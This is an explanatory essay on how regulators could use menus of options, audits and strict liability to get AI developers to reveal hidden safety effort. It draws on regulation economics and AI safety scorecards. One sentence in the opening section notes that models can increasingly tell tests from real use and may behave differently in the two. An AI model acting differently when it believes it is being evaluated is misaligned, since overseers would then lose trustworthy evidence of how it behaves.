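# Regulatory menus that lead AI developers to reveal their safety effort

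## Why safety effort is hard to reward and what a menu could do

A regulatory menu is a set of options, each combining obligations with rewards, from which every regulated company picks one. Economists study such menus as a form of screening, in which a party that lacks some information offers several deals and learns from the one each counterpart picks. Under the proposal for artificial intelligence, a regulator would offer developers a choice between demanding rules with a reward and ordinary rules without one. If the regulator designs the two options well, only developers that find safety work comparatively cheap will choose the demanding rules.

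Regulators can't see most of a developer's safety effort, meaning the money, computing power and staff time it puts into making its models safe, and the delay it accepts to do so. They can read the company's safety framework, which is its policy for identifying and containing catastrophic risks, along with the report that accompanies a new model and the model's test scores. Safety effort produces all three, but a developer can also produce respectable versions without much of it.

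### How far the public record goes

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of twelve companies on behalf of SaferAI, a non-profit. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. They gave each company a mark between 0 and 100% on each criterion and published the reasoning behind all 780 marks. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard was strict, but a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

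These marks reflect what companies wrote down. A company with strong practice and thin documents can score below one with weak practice and fuller documents, and a company may promise things it never does. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model report, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits. Their method also gives credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality, so a danger threshold set too high to catch anything still earns marks. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The graders disclose this, and it need not mean bias, but it suggests that good drafting advice can raise a score whatever the company's actual safety practice.

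For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, benchmark results, press reports and a 35-question survey. Overall grades ran from C+ to F, and grades for safety frameworks from B- to F. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims, that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice. It could not grade spending on protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) because companies rarely disclose it. Reviewers for the Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already stressed a persistent gap between published frameworks and actual practice, pointing to a lack of independent oversight and measurable thresholds.

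The two scorecards also rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the Institute's 2026 panel graded Google DeepMind's framework slightly higher than Meta's. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to what each grader counts. They credited only explicit commitments, while others also credit research and model reports. That explanation is reasonable, but if a regulator based rewards on grades, a company's reward would depend partly on which grader the regulator chose.

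Part of the trouble is that the frameworks differ. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that they vary in how they define tiers of risk, where they set thresholds, how often they require evaluations, how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold, and what they promise to do once a model crosses one. Some would pause development, and others would even delete the model. Meta sorts risk into three levels and would stop development at the highest. NVIDIA scores models from one to five and requires more senior approval as the score rises, and Magic, a smaller developer, uses numerical cut-offs on capability benchmarks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, adds that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains, while others concentrate on catastrophic risks.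 Bengio and colleagues also note that there are no standardised external audits and that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their systems. Test scores are a weak substitute for that information because models can increasingly tell a test from real use and may behave differently in the two.

A deep audit, meaning an inspection with access to internal records, models and staff, would show much more and could establish whether a developer made the effort. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what such access would include: the insides of the model, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with employees. Most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and place the best current practice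 at the lowest. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also count the shortage of audit providers among the most urgent problems. A regulator that wanted to inspect every developer thoroughly every year would therefore lack both the methods and the people.

Formal models of safety investment often avoid this difficulty by assuming an audit that works. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, and shows that the supplier may invest too little in safety because it does not collect the full value its investment creates for others. In this model, an enforced minimum level of safety raises investment, but enforcement depends on a properly designed audit and large enough fines. The paper also deals with everyday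 errors, such as a chatbot's bad legal advice, and sets catastrophic risks aside. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models a game between an auditor and a company that must remove the influence of certain data from its model. The auditor knows the model's key technical parameter and the share of data to be removed. Such models can help a regulator decide how strict to be once inspection is possible, but they are less useful to one that can carry out only a few inspections and does not know where to direct them.

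### Hidden action and hidden type

The regulator does not know how much effort a developer makes or what that effort costs the developer. Economists call the effort a hidden action. The cost is part of the developer's hidden type, which is everything the developer knows about itself that the regulator does not. High safety effort costs a diligent developer relatively little because of its skills, systems or values. The same effort is expensive for a high-cost developer, which is therefore more tempted to skimp. Economists call the problems caused by hidden action moral hazard and those caused by hidden type adverse selection.

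A regulator cannot infer either fact from results, because results also depend on chance and difficulty. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) describes a similar problem with AI agents hired to do jobs. The outcome of a job depends on the agent's type, its action and a random element, and the client cannot observe the type or the action. AI developers and their regulator are in much the same position.

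Suppose a developer that makes a high effort on safety has a 5% chance of a serious incident in a given year, one that skimps has a 15% chance, and the regulator initially thinks the two equally likely. After a year without an incident, the probability that the developer made a high effort rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. A clean year is very weak evidence of high effort because most developers that skimp will have one too. An incident is more informative, but it still leaves a 25% chance that the developer made a high effort.

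The two developers' tasks may also differ in risk. The careful developer might be building an agent that runs software unattended for days, with a 15% chance of an incident even with high effort, while the careless one sells a simple chatbot with a 10% chance. If both kinds of developer are equally common, an incident is evidence of high effort, because the developer responsible is 60% likely to be a careful one. A regulator that penalised incidents alone would therefore penalise careful developers more often.

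A single rule for all developers is not much better. If the rule requires only what the regulator can see, such as a published framework (which California's SB 53 already requires of large developers), both types comply and their compliance reveals nothing. This outcome, in which different types make the same choice, is called pooling. If the rule requires high effort, both types will report high effort, and the regulator will still have to audit each developer. No single level of reward or penalty suits every developer either. A payment large enough to persuade a high-cost developer is more than a diligent one needs, and a smaller payment may persuade only the diligent one.

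A regulator cannot rely on simply asking companies about their safety effort. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) raises the standard objection that a company will misreport its type whenever a false answer brings a better outcome. Companies may also decline to answer. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asked nine companies how many full-time technical staff worked on their safety research teams. Five returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". Even with every company's headcount, the regulator would not know how much money those staff cost, how much their work delayed the company, or how the company would behave if that work became inconvenient.

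### What a menu is

Car insurers face a similar problem and have an old answer to it. A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. Let an insurer offer full cover for $900 a year, or cover with a $1,000 deductible for $600, and suppose that every claim exceeds the deductible. A careful driver with a 10% chance of a claim expects to pay $600 + $100 = $700 with the deductible, and prefers it to full cover. A careless driver with a 40% chance expects to pay $600 + $400 = $1,000, and prefers full cover at $900. The insurer has asked nobody how they drive, yet the choice of policy tells it. (Real drivers also dislike risk for its own sake and misjudge their own driving, so the real separation is messier.)

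The insurer can tell the drivers apart only if it sets the right prices. If it charged $850 for the policy with the deductible, even the careful driver would expect to pay $950 in total, so everyone would buy full cover and the insurer would learn nothing from their choices.

A menu has to meet two requirements. First, every type must prefer the option intended for it to the others, which is called incentive compatibility. *Principal-agent problems with adverse selection* (2026) compares what a type gets from its own contract with its "temptation value", the most it could get by taking a contract meant for another type. Second, every type must prefer its intended option to leaving altogether, which economists call individual rationality. *Matching-with-Contracts for the AI-RAN Market* (2026), about selling AI services over wireless networks, treats these two requirements as the standard constraints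 on any menu. An AI developer could leave by withdrawing its products from the country or moving its work to another one. If the ordinary option is too demanding, the regulator may therefore lose the developers it most wants to monitor.

Singh and colleagues use the possibility of leaving to keep out providers that break the rules. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks from a set of licences, each of which ties the price it may charge to evidence from tests of its model. A provider that breaks the rules cannot expect to recover the fee under any licence, so it stays out, while a compliant provider can expect a profit under at least one. Singh and colleagues prove that such a set of licences exists only if a random mixture of failing models also counts as failing. Otherwise a provider with two failing models could switch between them at random and pass. (The set of failing cases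 must also include its own boundary.) Rules are commonly written as checklists, and those on which a single failed item means overall failure typically violate the mixture condition. This limits what a menu can do with test results alone. It is also a reason to attach deep audits to at least one option, since the tests in this design measure a model's behaviour but not the effort behind it.

Learning a developer's type involves a standard trade-off, which *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) describes. To get truthful choices, the menu's designer must leave some types better off than they would be if their type were known. This surplus is called an information rent. With a single contract for everyone, the regulator doesn't have to give up anything to separate types, but the terms fit many of them badly. A menu is therefore worth offering only if the regulator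 acts on what it learns, for instance by sending its few auditors where skimping is more likely.

### Three routes to the hidden information

A menu is one of three ways the regulator could learn about a developer's safety effort. The regulator first offers a set of options, then learns from the developer's choice. The aim is sorting, which means that different types of developer choose different options. Economists call this separation.

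A developer can also move first by sending a costly signal, a visible act that burdens a diligent developer less than a high-cost one, so that the high-cost developer does not find it worth imitating. Letting outside testers publish whatever they find might qualify, if a developer with good practices has less to fear from it. Reassuring statements do not qualify, because they are equally easy for every developer to make. The Future of Life Institute reports that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, the leadership's public messaging diverged from the company's commercial conduct and stance on legislation.

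The third route is verification on demand, where auditors inspect a developer because it asks for an audit or makes a claim that triggers one. The information comes from the inspection itself, so this route needs competent auditors more than the other two do, but it uses them only on developers that come forward. In practice the routes overlap, because a menu option can include audits and publicly choosing a demanding option is a kind of signal.

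### Two developers and two tracks

In an invented example, with all amounts in millions of dollars a year, a regulator offers developers two tracks. The open track requires high safety effort and deep audits, and its reward is worth 30 to any developer that chooses it. The reward might be preference in public contracts or a safe harbour, which protects developers that meet a stated standard from some legal liability. The standard track carries ordinary obligations and no reward, and its value is set at 0.

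| | Diligent developer | High-cost developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sustained high safety effort | 20 | 60 |
| Reward on the open track | 30 | 30 |
| Value of the standard track | 0 | 0 |

The regulator knows these figures but does not know which developer is which. It wants the diligent developer to choose the open track and make the effort, and the high-cost developer to choose the standard track. Nothing in the table yet prevents the high-cost developer from choosing the open track, collecting the 30 and secretly not spending the 60.

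## Writing two tracks so that developers sort themselves

An expected penalty can keep the high-cost developer from doing this, but the regulator first has to decide what it wants a developer's choice to reveal. Developers differ in how much safety effort costs them, how dangerous their models are, how competent they are and what they intend. A menu can reveal a difference only if that difference changes which option is best for the developer.

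### Which differences a menu can bring out

Developers are easiest to sort by their cost of effort. Suppose the open track's full effort costs the diligent developer 20 and the high-cost developer 60, and half that effort costs them 10 and 30. The diligent developer then needs a smaller extra reward than the high-cost one for each increase in effort. The option meant for diligent developers must be relatively cheaper for them, which economists call the single-crossing condition. The name comes from a graph of reward against effort, where each developer has a line through the combinations it finds equally good. The high-cost developer's line is steeper everywhere, so the two lines can cross only once. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005), a survey of work on regulated monopolies, uses a version in which the difference between two types' profits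 always grows as the regulated price rises.

Riskiness does not meet the condition. Suppose one developer sells a simple chatbot, another sells an agent that could do enormous damage, and high effort costs each of them 20. Most of that damage would fall on other people, so neither company counts it as a cost. Both gain 10 by joining the open track and complying, and no combination of effort and reward will make them choose differently. The regulator would need to add a term that costs developers more as the danger rises. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not at fault, does this, and one menu proposed for AI offers it as the alternative to audits.

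The wrong reward can undo the condition even where costs differ. A safe harbour is worth most to a developer that expects many lawsuits, which may well be the high-cost one. If it is worth 30 to the diligent developer and 70 to the high-cost developer, both would gain 10 by joining and complying, but the high-cost developer would gain 70 by joining and skimping. The problem shrinks if courts can withdraw the protection once an incident reveals the skimping.

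A capable developer can make safety effort at low cost, but it can also hide the absence of that effort. For example, an expert developer might have an effort cost of 20 and be so good at producing convincing records that its expected penalty for skimping is only 15. A clumsy developer might have a cost of 60 and an expected penalty of 35. With a reward of 30, the expert earns 10 by complying and 15 by skimping, so it joins the rewarded track and skimps. The clumsy developer would lose 5 by doing the same, so it stays on the standard track. To an outsider, this looks like successful sorting even though neither developer has made the effort.

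Good intentions affect a developer's choice mostly by lowering its net cost of safety. A company that spends 60 on safety but values 45 of that for its own sake has a net cost of 15, so it will choose as a diligent developer does. A developer that plans to deceive the regulator is harder to sort because it has no effort cost, so only the expected penalty keeps it off the open track.

### Complying, skimping or staying out

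The example therefore sorts developers by their cost of effort. Each developer has three options: join the open track and make the effort, join the open track and skimp, or take the other track. The expected penalty for skimping is the chance of an audit, times the chance that the audit catches it, times the loss if it does. For now, this penalty is the same for both developers.

| | Diligent developer | High-cost developer |
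|---|---|---|
| Standard track | 0 | 0 |
| Open track, high effort | 30 − 20 = 10 | 30 − 60 = −30 |
| Open track, skimping | 30 − expected penalty | 30 − expected penalty |

Honest participation sorts the two developers without any help, as the diligent one gains 10 and the high-cost one would lose 30. Skimping spoils this. With an expected penalty of 10, skimping on the open track is worth 20 to either developer, so both join and neither makes the effort. The same happens at any expected penalty below 20. At 25, skimping is worth only 5. The diligent developer now prefers to comply, but the high-cost developer still prefers 5 to nothing, so it joins and skimps. From 20 to just below 30, then, the open track holds both developers and the regulator cannot tell from their choices which one is making the effort. Once the expected penalty reaches 30, the high-cost developer has nothing to gain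 by joining and the two sort. (At exactly 20 or 30 a developer is indifferent, and the example assumes that it does what the regulator wants. A real regulator would want a margin.)

In *Contractibility Design*, a study of contracts that depend on costly evidence, Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) call this a double deviation, in which a party picks the option meant for another type and then also breaks its terms. In their model, the fine for a provable breach is so large that nobody commits one. An AI regulator whose audits are rare and imperfect can't count on that, so the size of the expected penalty matters a great deal here.

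The general rule uses the gap, meaning how much better off the open track leaves a developer than the standard track, before the cost of effort and any penalty. In the example the gap is 30. Sorting requires that

- the gap is at least 20, or the diligent developer will not join;
- the gap is at most 60, or the high-cost developer will find it worthwhile to join and comply;
- the expected penalty is at least as large as the gap, or the high-cost developer will join and skimp.

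The diligent developer must also prefer complying to skimping, which takes an expected penalty of at least 20. The other conditions already ensure that.

A larger reward thus requires a larger penalty, dollar for dollar. If the regulator cannot raise the expected penalty above 25, the menu fails with a reward of 30 but works with a reward of 24, because the diligent developer gains 4 by complying and the high-cost developer would lose 1 by skimping. Raising the open track's reward in response to disappointing results may therefore make them worse. If the expected penalty cannot reach 20, the menu will not work with any reward.

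The regulator will not know the figures of 20 and 60 exactly. If it believes that high effort costs diligent developers between 15 and 28, and high-cost developers at least 50, a gap of 30 separates the two groups anywhere in those ranges. A gap of 45 would also work, but it would need an expected penalty 50% larger.

The main practical advantage of a menu over a universal duty is that it can work with a smaller expected penalty. If the regulator required high effort from everyone, the high-cost developer would save 60 by skimping, so the expected penalty would have to be at least 60. Under the menu it can be as little as 20, because the menu does not require high effort from the high-cost developer.

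### Burdens on the standard track

The regulator can also widen the gap by making the standard track worse. If it adds reporting duties that cost each developer on that track 10 a year, the track is worth −10 and the gap grows to 40. The diligent developer is then 20 better off on the open track, up from 10. But the high-cost developer now gets −10 if it stays on the standard track, so the expected penalty for joining the open track and skimping has to rise to 40. A tougher standard track therefore doesn't spare the regulator any enforcement on the open one. Raising the reward by 10 instead would have the same effect on both developers' choices and on the penalty needed.

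Rewards and burdens differ in who pays. If the regulator replaced the reward with a burden of 30 on the standard track, the gap would still be 30 and the developers would still sort themselves, but each would be 30 worse off. The diligent developer would comply at a loss of 20. If its business in the country were worth less than 20 a year, it would leave, even though the regulator wanted to keep it.

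Exit also limits how far burdens can widen the gap. Suppose the high-cost developer's business in the country is worth 25 a year. It will accept burdens of up to 25 on the standard track. If the burden is 40, it would rather leave and lose 25, so it compares the open track with leaving. An expected penalty of 55 is then enough to deter it from joining the open track and skimping, whereas the rule for a gap of 70 would have required 70. But the standard track is then empty, and the developer the regulator most wanted to watch has left the country.

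### When the riskiest developers take the lighter track

Sorting by cost puts the developers that find safety expensive under the lighter rules. Whether that is a good result depends on why they find it expensive. A small company with modest models may lack the staff for elaborate safety work, and there is little harm in skipping it. But a company with very capable models may find safety expensive because those models are hard to make safe.

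Suppose high effort cuts the expected harm to other people, again in millions of dollars a year, from 60 to 20 for the diligent developer's models and from 200 to 50 for the high-cost developer's. The diligent developer's effort prevents 40 of harm at a cost of 20, a net benefit of 20. The high-cost developer's effort would prevent 150 at a cost of 60, a net benefit of 90. A menu that perfectly sorts the two developers gets high effort only from the diligent one, so it secures a net benefit of 20 out of a possible 110.

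In such a case the regulator should want pooling on the open track. It could achieve this with a gap of 60 and an expected penalty of 60, which would make the high-cost developer just willing to comply. Rewards would then total 120, up from 30. If the regulator pays them in cash, the taxes that fund them do some economic damage. Armstrong and Sappington cite a suggested figure of about 30 cents per dollar raised in developed countries. At that rate, the extra 90 in rewards would cost society about 27, far less than the 90 it would gain. However, a regulator that can raise the expected penalty to 30 but not to 60 has to choose between a menu that leaves out the riskier developer and a universal rule that it cannot enforce.

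No choice of rewards gets the high-cost developer to make high effort while the diligent one stays on the standard track, because any reward big enough to persuade the first would also draw in the second. Armstrong and Sappington describe a similar conflict with a monopoly that knows the demand for its product when the regulator does not. If unit costs fall as output grows, the regulator would like a lower price when demand is high. A firm with high demand would want a large payment in return, because the price cut applies to many units. A firm with low demand loses less from the same cut, so it would claim high demand and keep the part of the payment that exceeds its loss. The regulator often does best to set one price and one payment whatever demand the firm reports, even if it does not mind leaving the firm a profit.

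Some of the difficulty goes away if regulators can observe part of the risk. They could make the open track's duties compulsory above a certain level of model capability and offer the menu only below it, so that the developers sorting themselves by cost are about equally dangerous. They could also treat the choice of the standard track as information and supervise those developers more closely. But developers will anticipate this, so if closer supervision costs a developer 10 a year, the expected penalty on the open track must rise by the same amount.

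### What the theory of regulated monopolies established

The mathematics of such menus comes from work on monopolies like water and electricity companies. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) study a regulator that does not know the firm's production costs. The regulator sets a price and a subsidy for each cost the firm might report, so that the firm is never forced to make a loss and never gains by misreporting. Reporting a cost therefore amounts to picking from a menu. Under the revelation principle, a standard result that Singh and colleagues review, a regulator can achieve any outcome that is possible under some set of rules by asking agents for their type, on terms that make the truth their best answer.

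Armstrong and Sappington give a version with only two possible costs. As an invented example, suppose the firm's cost per unit is $4 or $6, each equally likely, and it sells 20 − p units at a price of p dollars. The regulator would like the price to equal the cost. But if it set the price at whatever cost the firm reported, a firm with a cost of $4 could report $6 and sell 14 units at a profit of $2 each, or $28 in all. To get that firm to report its true cost, the regulator has to let it make the same $28 when it reports $4.

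The regulator can reduce this surplus by treating the high-cost firm worse. If a firm that reports $6 must charge $7, it sells 13 units, and the low-cost firm can gain only $26 by imitating it. (The regulator adjusts the subsidy so that a genuine high-cost firm just breaks even.) The loss is that, when costs really are high, customers forgo a unit that was worth slightly more to them than it cost to make. The best price for the high-cost firm is

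high cost + (chance of low cost ÷ chance of high cost) × (1 − weight on profit) × (cost difference),

where the weight on profit is how much the regulator values a dollar in the firm's hands compared with a dollar in consumers' hands. With a weight of one half this is 6 + 1 × 0.5 × 2 = $7. The price for the low-cost firm stays at its cost, since a high-cost firm has no wish to imitate it. With a weight of 1, the regulator would not mind the surplus and would leave both prices alone.

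Baron and Myerson's model takes the firm's cost as given, so effort cannot reduce it. Laffont and Tirole's *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986) added effort. *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to that year's economics prize, describes the model. A firm's actual cost equals its inherent cost minus whatever its manager saves by working hard. The regulator sees the actual cost but neither of its parts, so an inefficient firm that tries hard can have the same observed cost as an efficient one that does not.

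Laffont and Tirole proved that the regulator's best policy is a menu in which each contract sets a fixed payment and the share of any cost overrun that the regulator will cover. The firm chooses a contract by announcing the cost it expects. The most efficient firm takes a contract with no cost sharing, keeps every dollar it saves and makes the full effort. All other firms take contracts that reimburse part of their costs, and they make less than the full effort. Every firm except the least efficient keeps a surplus. Laffont and Tirole (1988) later described this as a trade-off between revealing information and producing efficiently. Slack at a high-cost firm therefore doesn't prove that its regulator has made a mistake, because some slack remains even under the best available policy.

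The same trade-off appears if the AI regulator adds an option that asks for half of the high effort. The high-cost developer needs a payment of 30 to accept it. But the diligent developer could take the same option at a cost of 10 and keep 20, so the regulator must now pay the diligent developer 40 to make the high effort. The table assumes that audits deter skimping on every option.

| Effort asked of the high-cost developer | Reward to the high-cost developer | Lowest reward for the diligent developer's full effort | Diligent developer's surplus |
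|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Half | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Full | 60 | 60 | 40 |

Each time the regulator raises its requirement for high-cost developers by one step, it gives every diligent developer another 20. This is expensive when most developers are diligent, so the regulator should then require little of the high-cost ones. It should require more of them when few developers are diligent.

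The regulator doesn't always have to leave a surplus. Armstrong and Sappington also consider a firm whose fixed costs are higher when its unit costs are lower. Such a firm cannot exaggerate its unit costs without understating its fixed costs. In the numerical example, if the $4 firm's fixed costs exceed the $6 firm's by between $28 and $32, the incentives to exaggerate the two costs cancel out, and the regulator can set both prices at cost and leave no surplus. This case is plausible for AI, though the range is narrow, because a developer whose safety effort costs less may have paid for that earlier, in research and secure infrastructure.

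### Where AI developers differ from monopolies

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator can see the firm's actual costs in its accounts, but nothing comparable exists for safety. A fixed reward on the open track resembles a fixed-price contract, because the developer keeps whatever it does not spend. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Laffont and Tirole later showed that if a regulator cannot verify quality and customers cannot judge it before they buy, a fixed price leads the firm to save money on quality, so a regulator that cares about quality should reimburse more of the firm's costs. *Regulating a Monopoly with Quality Choice under Asymmetric Information*, which extends Baron and Myerson's model, finds that quality is lower when the regulator does not know the firm's costs.

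Reimbursing safety spending helps only if receipts are easier to check than effort. If the regulator repaid half of all documented safety spending, high effort would cost the two developers 10 and 30. A reward of 15 would then sort them, and an expected penalty of 15 would be enough to deter skimping. But a high-cost developer that skimped and got false receipts past the regulator would collect 30 in repayments on top of the reward of 15. The temptation to skimp would then be 45, which is larger than before.

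Without a meter, the regulator has to rely on audits, and theory offers some guidance on where to send them. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) derives an optimal policy in which the regulator audits firms that report high costs, because a monopoly gains by reporting them. An AI developer gains by choosing the open track, so the audits that support sorting belong there. This conflicts with sending auditors where skimping is more likely, which is the standard track once developers have sorted themselves successfully.

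Many regulators also cannot pay the companies they regulate. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, studied Baron and Myerson's problem with payments ruled out. They found conditions under which the best policy is a simple price cap, and showed that it can be best to set the cap so low that firms with the highest costs drop out. An AI regulator with no reward to offer may likewise do as well with a single rule as with two tracks. However, a developer that drops out, unlike a water company, can continue operating from abroad.

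### Developers that differ in several ways at once

So far the two developers have differed in only one way. Suppose instead that the reward is preference in public contracts, worth 70 to developers that sell to governments and 10 to those that do not, and the expected penalty is 70.

| Cost of high effort | Reward worth 10 | Reward worth 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Standard track | Open track, complies |
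| 60 | Standard track | Open track, complies |

The developers have sorted themselves by whether they sell to governments, so the regulator can't learn anything about their cost of effort from their choices. A choice between two tracks shows only whether the reward is worth more to a developer than the cheapest way of earning it would cost. A regulator that infers more than this will misjudge developers on both tracks. A reward that is worth about the same to every developer, such as money, avoids this problem.

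A developer may also find it cheap to protect its model weights and expensive to test its models thoroughly, or the reverse, so the regulator has to decide whether to offer one menu for both or a separate menu for each. Armstrong and Sappington analyse the corresponding problem for a monopoly with two products, each with a low or a high cost. The answer depends on how strongly the two costs are correlated. The regulator can apply Baron and Myerson's formula to each product separately if one product is at least twice as likely to have a low cost when the other's cost is low (say, 80%) as when it is high (say, 30%).

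With chances of 50% and 40%, the regulator should link the two. It then distorts the price of a high-cost product less if the firm's other product has a low cost, and more if both have high costs. Firms with a low cost for just one product are common in this case, and firms with high costs for both are rarer, so treating claims of high costs for both products harshly does little damage and discourages false claims. For AI, the analogous menu would relax the testing requirement only a little for a developer that accepts strict security rules, and rather more for one that finds both expensive. These results hold when the two products are alike. There is no general rule, because when a firm has private knowledge of both its costs and its demand, the regulator may want to set a price below cost.

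### Why real menus have few options

In Laffont and Tirole's theory, each possible cost level has its own contract, but real menus seldom have more than a handful of options. One explanation is the cost of writing each option. Corrao and colleagues show that any cost of defining and drafting terms in advance, however small, makes the best menu finite, while the cost of proving a breach afterwards on its own does not.

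When a new option is added between two neighbouring options a distance t apart, the benefit from fitting types more closely shrinks with the cube of t, but the burden of distinguishing the new option from its neighbours shrinks only with the square. If t falls to a tenth of its size, the benefit falls to a thousandth and the burden to a hundredth. Once the options are close enough together, drafting another is therefore not worthwhile.

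In the procurement application, the best number of effort levels differs by at most one from 1 + β²/(12ακ), where β is how quickly the cost of effort accelerates, α is how strongly that cost depends on the contractor's type, and κ is the cost of drafting. With α and β at 1 and κ at 1/32, the formula gives about 3.7, and the best menu has four levels: none, a third, two thirds and full effort. The formula doesn't include the value of the effort to the buyer, so high stakes alone don't justify a more elaborate menu. For AI, drafting is likely to be expensive, as companies define tiers of risk differently in their safety frameworks.

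Simple menus can also perform surprisingly well. Rogerson (2003), in *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, studied a choice between a fixed price and full reimbursement of costs, which some American regulators have offered to companies. He showed that this menu secures at least three quarters of the gain from Laffont and Tirole's full menu if all cost levels are equally likely and the cost of effort rises with its square. Garrett argues, on different grounds, that a buyer can do no better than to offer the same two contracts if it does not know how suppliers feel about effort and wants to minimize the most it could expect to pay.

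Rogerson's pair can also perform badly. In *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts*, Chu and Sappington dropped the assumption that all cost levels are equally likely. When the range of possible costs was wide and high costs were much more common than low ones, the pair secured less than 20% of the possible gain. The fixed price induces either full effort or none, and a price high enough to attract high-cost suppliers overpays everyone else. They replaced the fixed price with a contract that reimburses part of the supplier's costs, which induces moderate effort from many suppliers. The new pair secured more than 80% of the gain in the same case, and at least 73% in every setting they analysed. An AI regulator that expects most developers to be high-cost should therefore be wary of setting the maximum demand for the open track, because a moderate demand that many developers could meet may achieve more.

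## Audit or strict liability: testing a menu proposed for AI

In March 2026 the Harvard economist Roland Fryer proposed another two-option menu in *The Economics of Regulating AI* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article. Each firm would choose between opening itself to a certified auditor and staying opaque under strict liability for any harm it causes. The menu would sort firms by how dangerous their AI is, not by what safety costs them.

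The article describes the result in two opposite ways. It first says that safe firms take liability and risky ones accept oversight, then that safe firms take the audit and risky ones take liability. *WSJ Opinion*, a summary that a reader posted online, gives only the later version, with an audit that is cheap for a safe firm and ruinous for one with something to hide. Safe firms have a reason for either choice, since they expect to cause little harm and have little to fear from an auditor, but no single set of terms can produce both results.

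### Which firm takes the audit

Suppose a firm's AI could cause $10 billion of harm. The chance of this each year is 0.1% at a safe firm and 2% at a risky one. An audit costs either firm $30 million. Auditors would also require the risky firm to spend $60 million on repairs, which would make it as safe as the safe firm. A firm that takes the audit and makes any required repairs does not pay for harm. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars a year.

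| | Safe firm | Risky firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment under full liability | 10 | 200 |
| Audit | 30 | 30 |
| Repairs | 0 | 60 |
| Total cost of the audit option | 30 | 90 |

The safe firm takes liability, which costs it 10 instead of 30. The risky firm takes the audit, which costs it 90 instead of 200. The regulator therefore audits the firm that needs auditing, as the article described earlier.

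The opposite result would require an audit option that costs the safe firm less than 10 and the risky firm more than 200. Even if the audit were free, the risky firm would pay only 60 for repairs, so the regulator would have to add a penalty of at least 140 for firms that fail. That penalty would deter a risky firm that wanted the auditors' help.

Large penalties also make auditors' mistakes expensive for safe firms. Suppose the audit costs $5 million a year and failing it brings a fine of $1 billion. Risky firms will avoid the audit if auditors reliably catch them. But if auditors wrongly fail 1% of safe firms, the audit costs a safe firm an expected $5 million + $10 million = $15 million a year, so the firm prefers liability, which costs it $10 million.

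Safety lowers a firm's costs under both options, so which option safe firms choose depends on where safety saves them more. Full liability costs the risky firm 190 more than the safe one. If the gap under the audit option is smaller than that, as in the table, the menu can separate the firms only if the safe one chooses liability and the risky one chooses the audit. If the gap is larger, the menu can separate them only the other way around.

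The example also depends on the risky firm needing auditors to find out what to repair. If it already knew, it could take liability, spend 60 on the repairs and cut its expected payment to 10. That totals 70, less than the 90 it would pay under the audit option, so both firms would choose liability and the regulator would learn nothing. This would do no damage, because a firm that pays for all the harm it causes already has reason to make every repair that is worth its cost. The menu is more useful where liability gives firms too little reason to be careful, but there the liability option is also too attractive.

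### Firms that cannot pay

Few companies could pay $10 billion. If each firm in the example has assets of $1 billion and can lose no more than that, expected liability falls to $1 million a year for the safe firm and $20 million for the risky one. Both firms then prefer liability to the audit. The risky firm also has no reason to make the repairs on its own, since they would cost $60 million and reduce its expected liability by only $19 million. Other people bear $180 million of the $200 million in harm it can expect to cause each year.

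Lawyers call a party that cannot pay its full liability judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the standard analysis. A person with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. If spending x on care leaves a chance p(x) of causing harm h, the socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)h. An injurer whose assets y are smaller than h instead minimises x + p(x)y, and so takes less care. Below some level of assets, the injurer takes no care. A judgment-proof injurer may also take up activities that do more harm than good. In Shavell's example, a utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

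Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, which makes injurers pay only if they failed to take proper care. Taking that care removes all liability under negligence, whereas under strict liability it only reduces the chance of having to pay. Shavell assumed that the burden of care was non-monetary. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a response to this analysis, shows that the ranking reverses if care costs money. Much safety effort does cost money, so Fryer's choice of strict liability may be the better one. With assets of $1 billion, however, neither rule would get the risky firm to make the repairs, because it would spend 60 to save at most 20.

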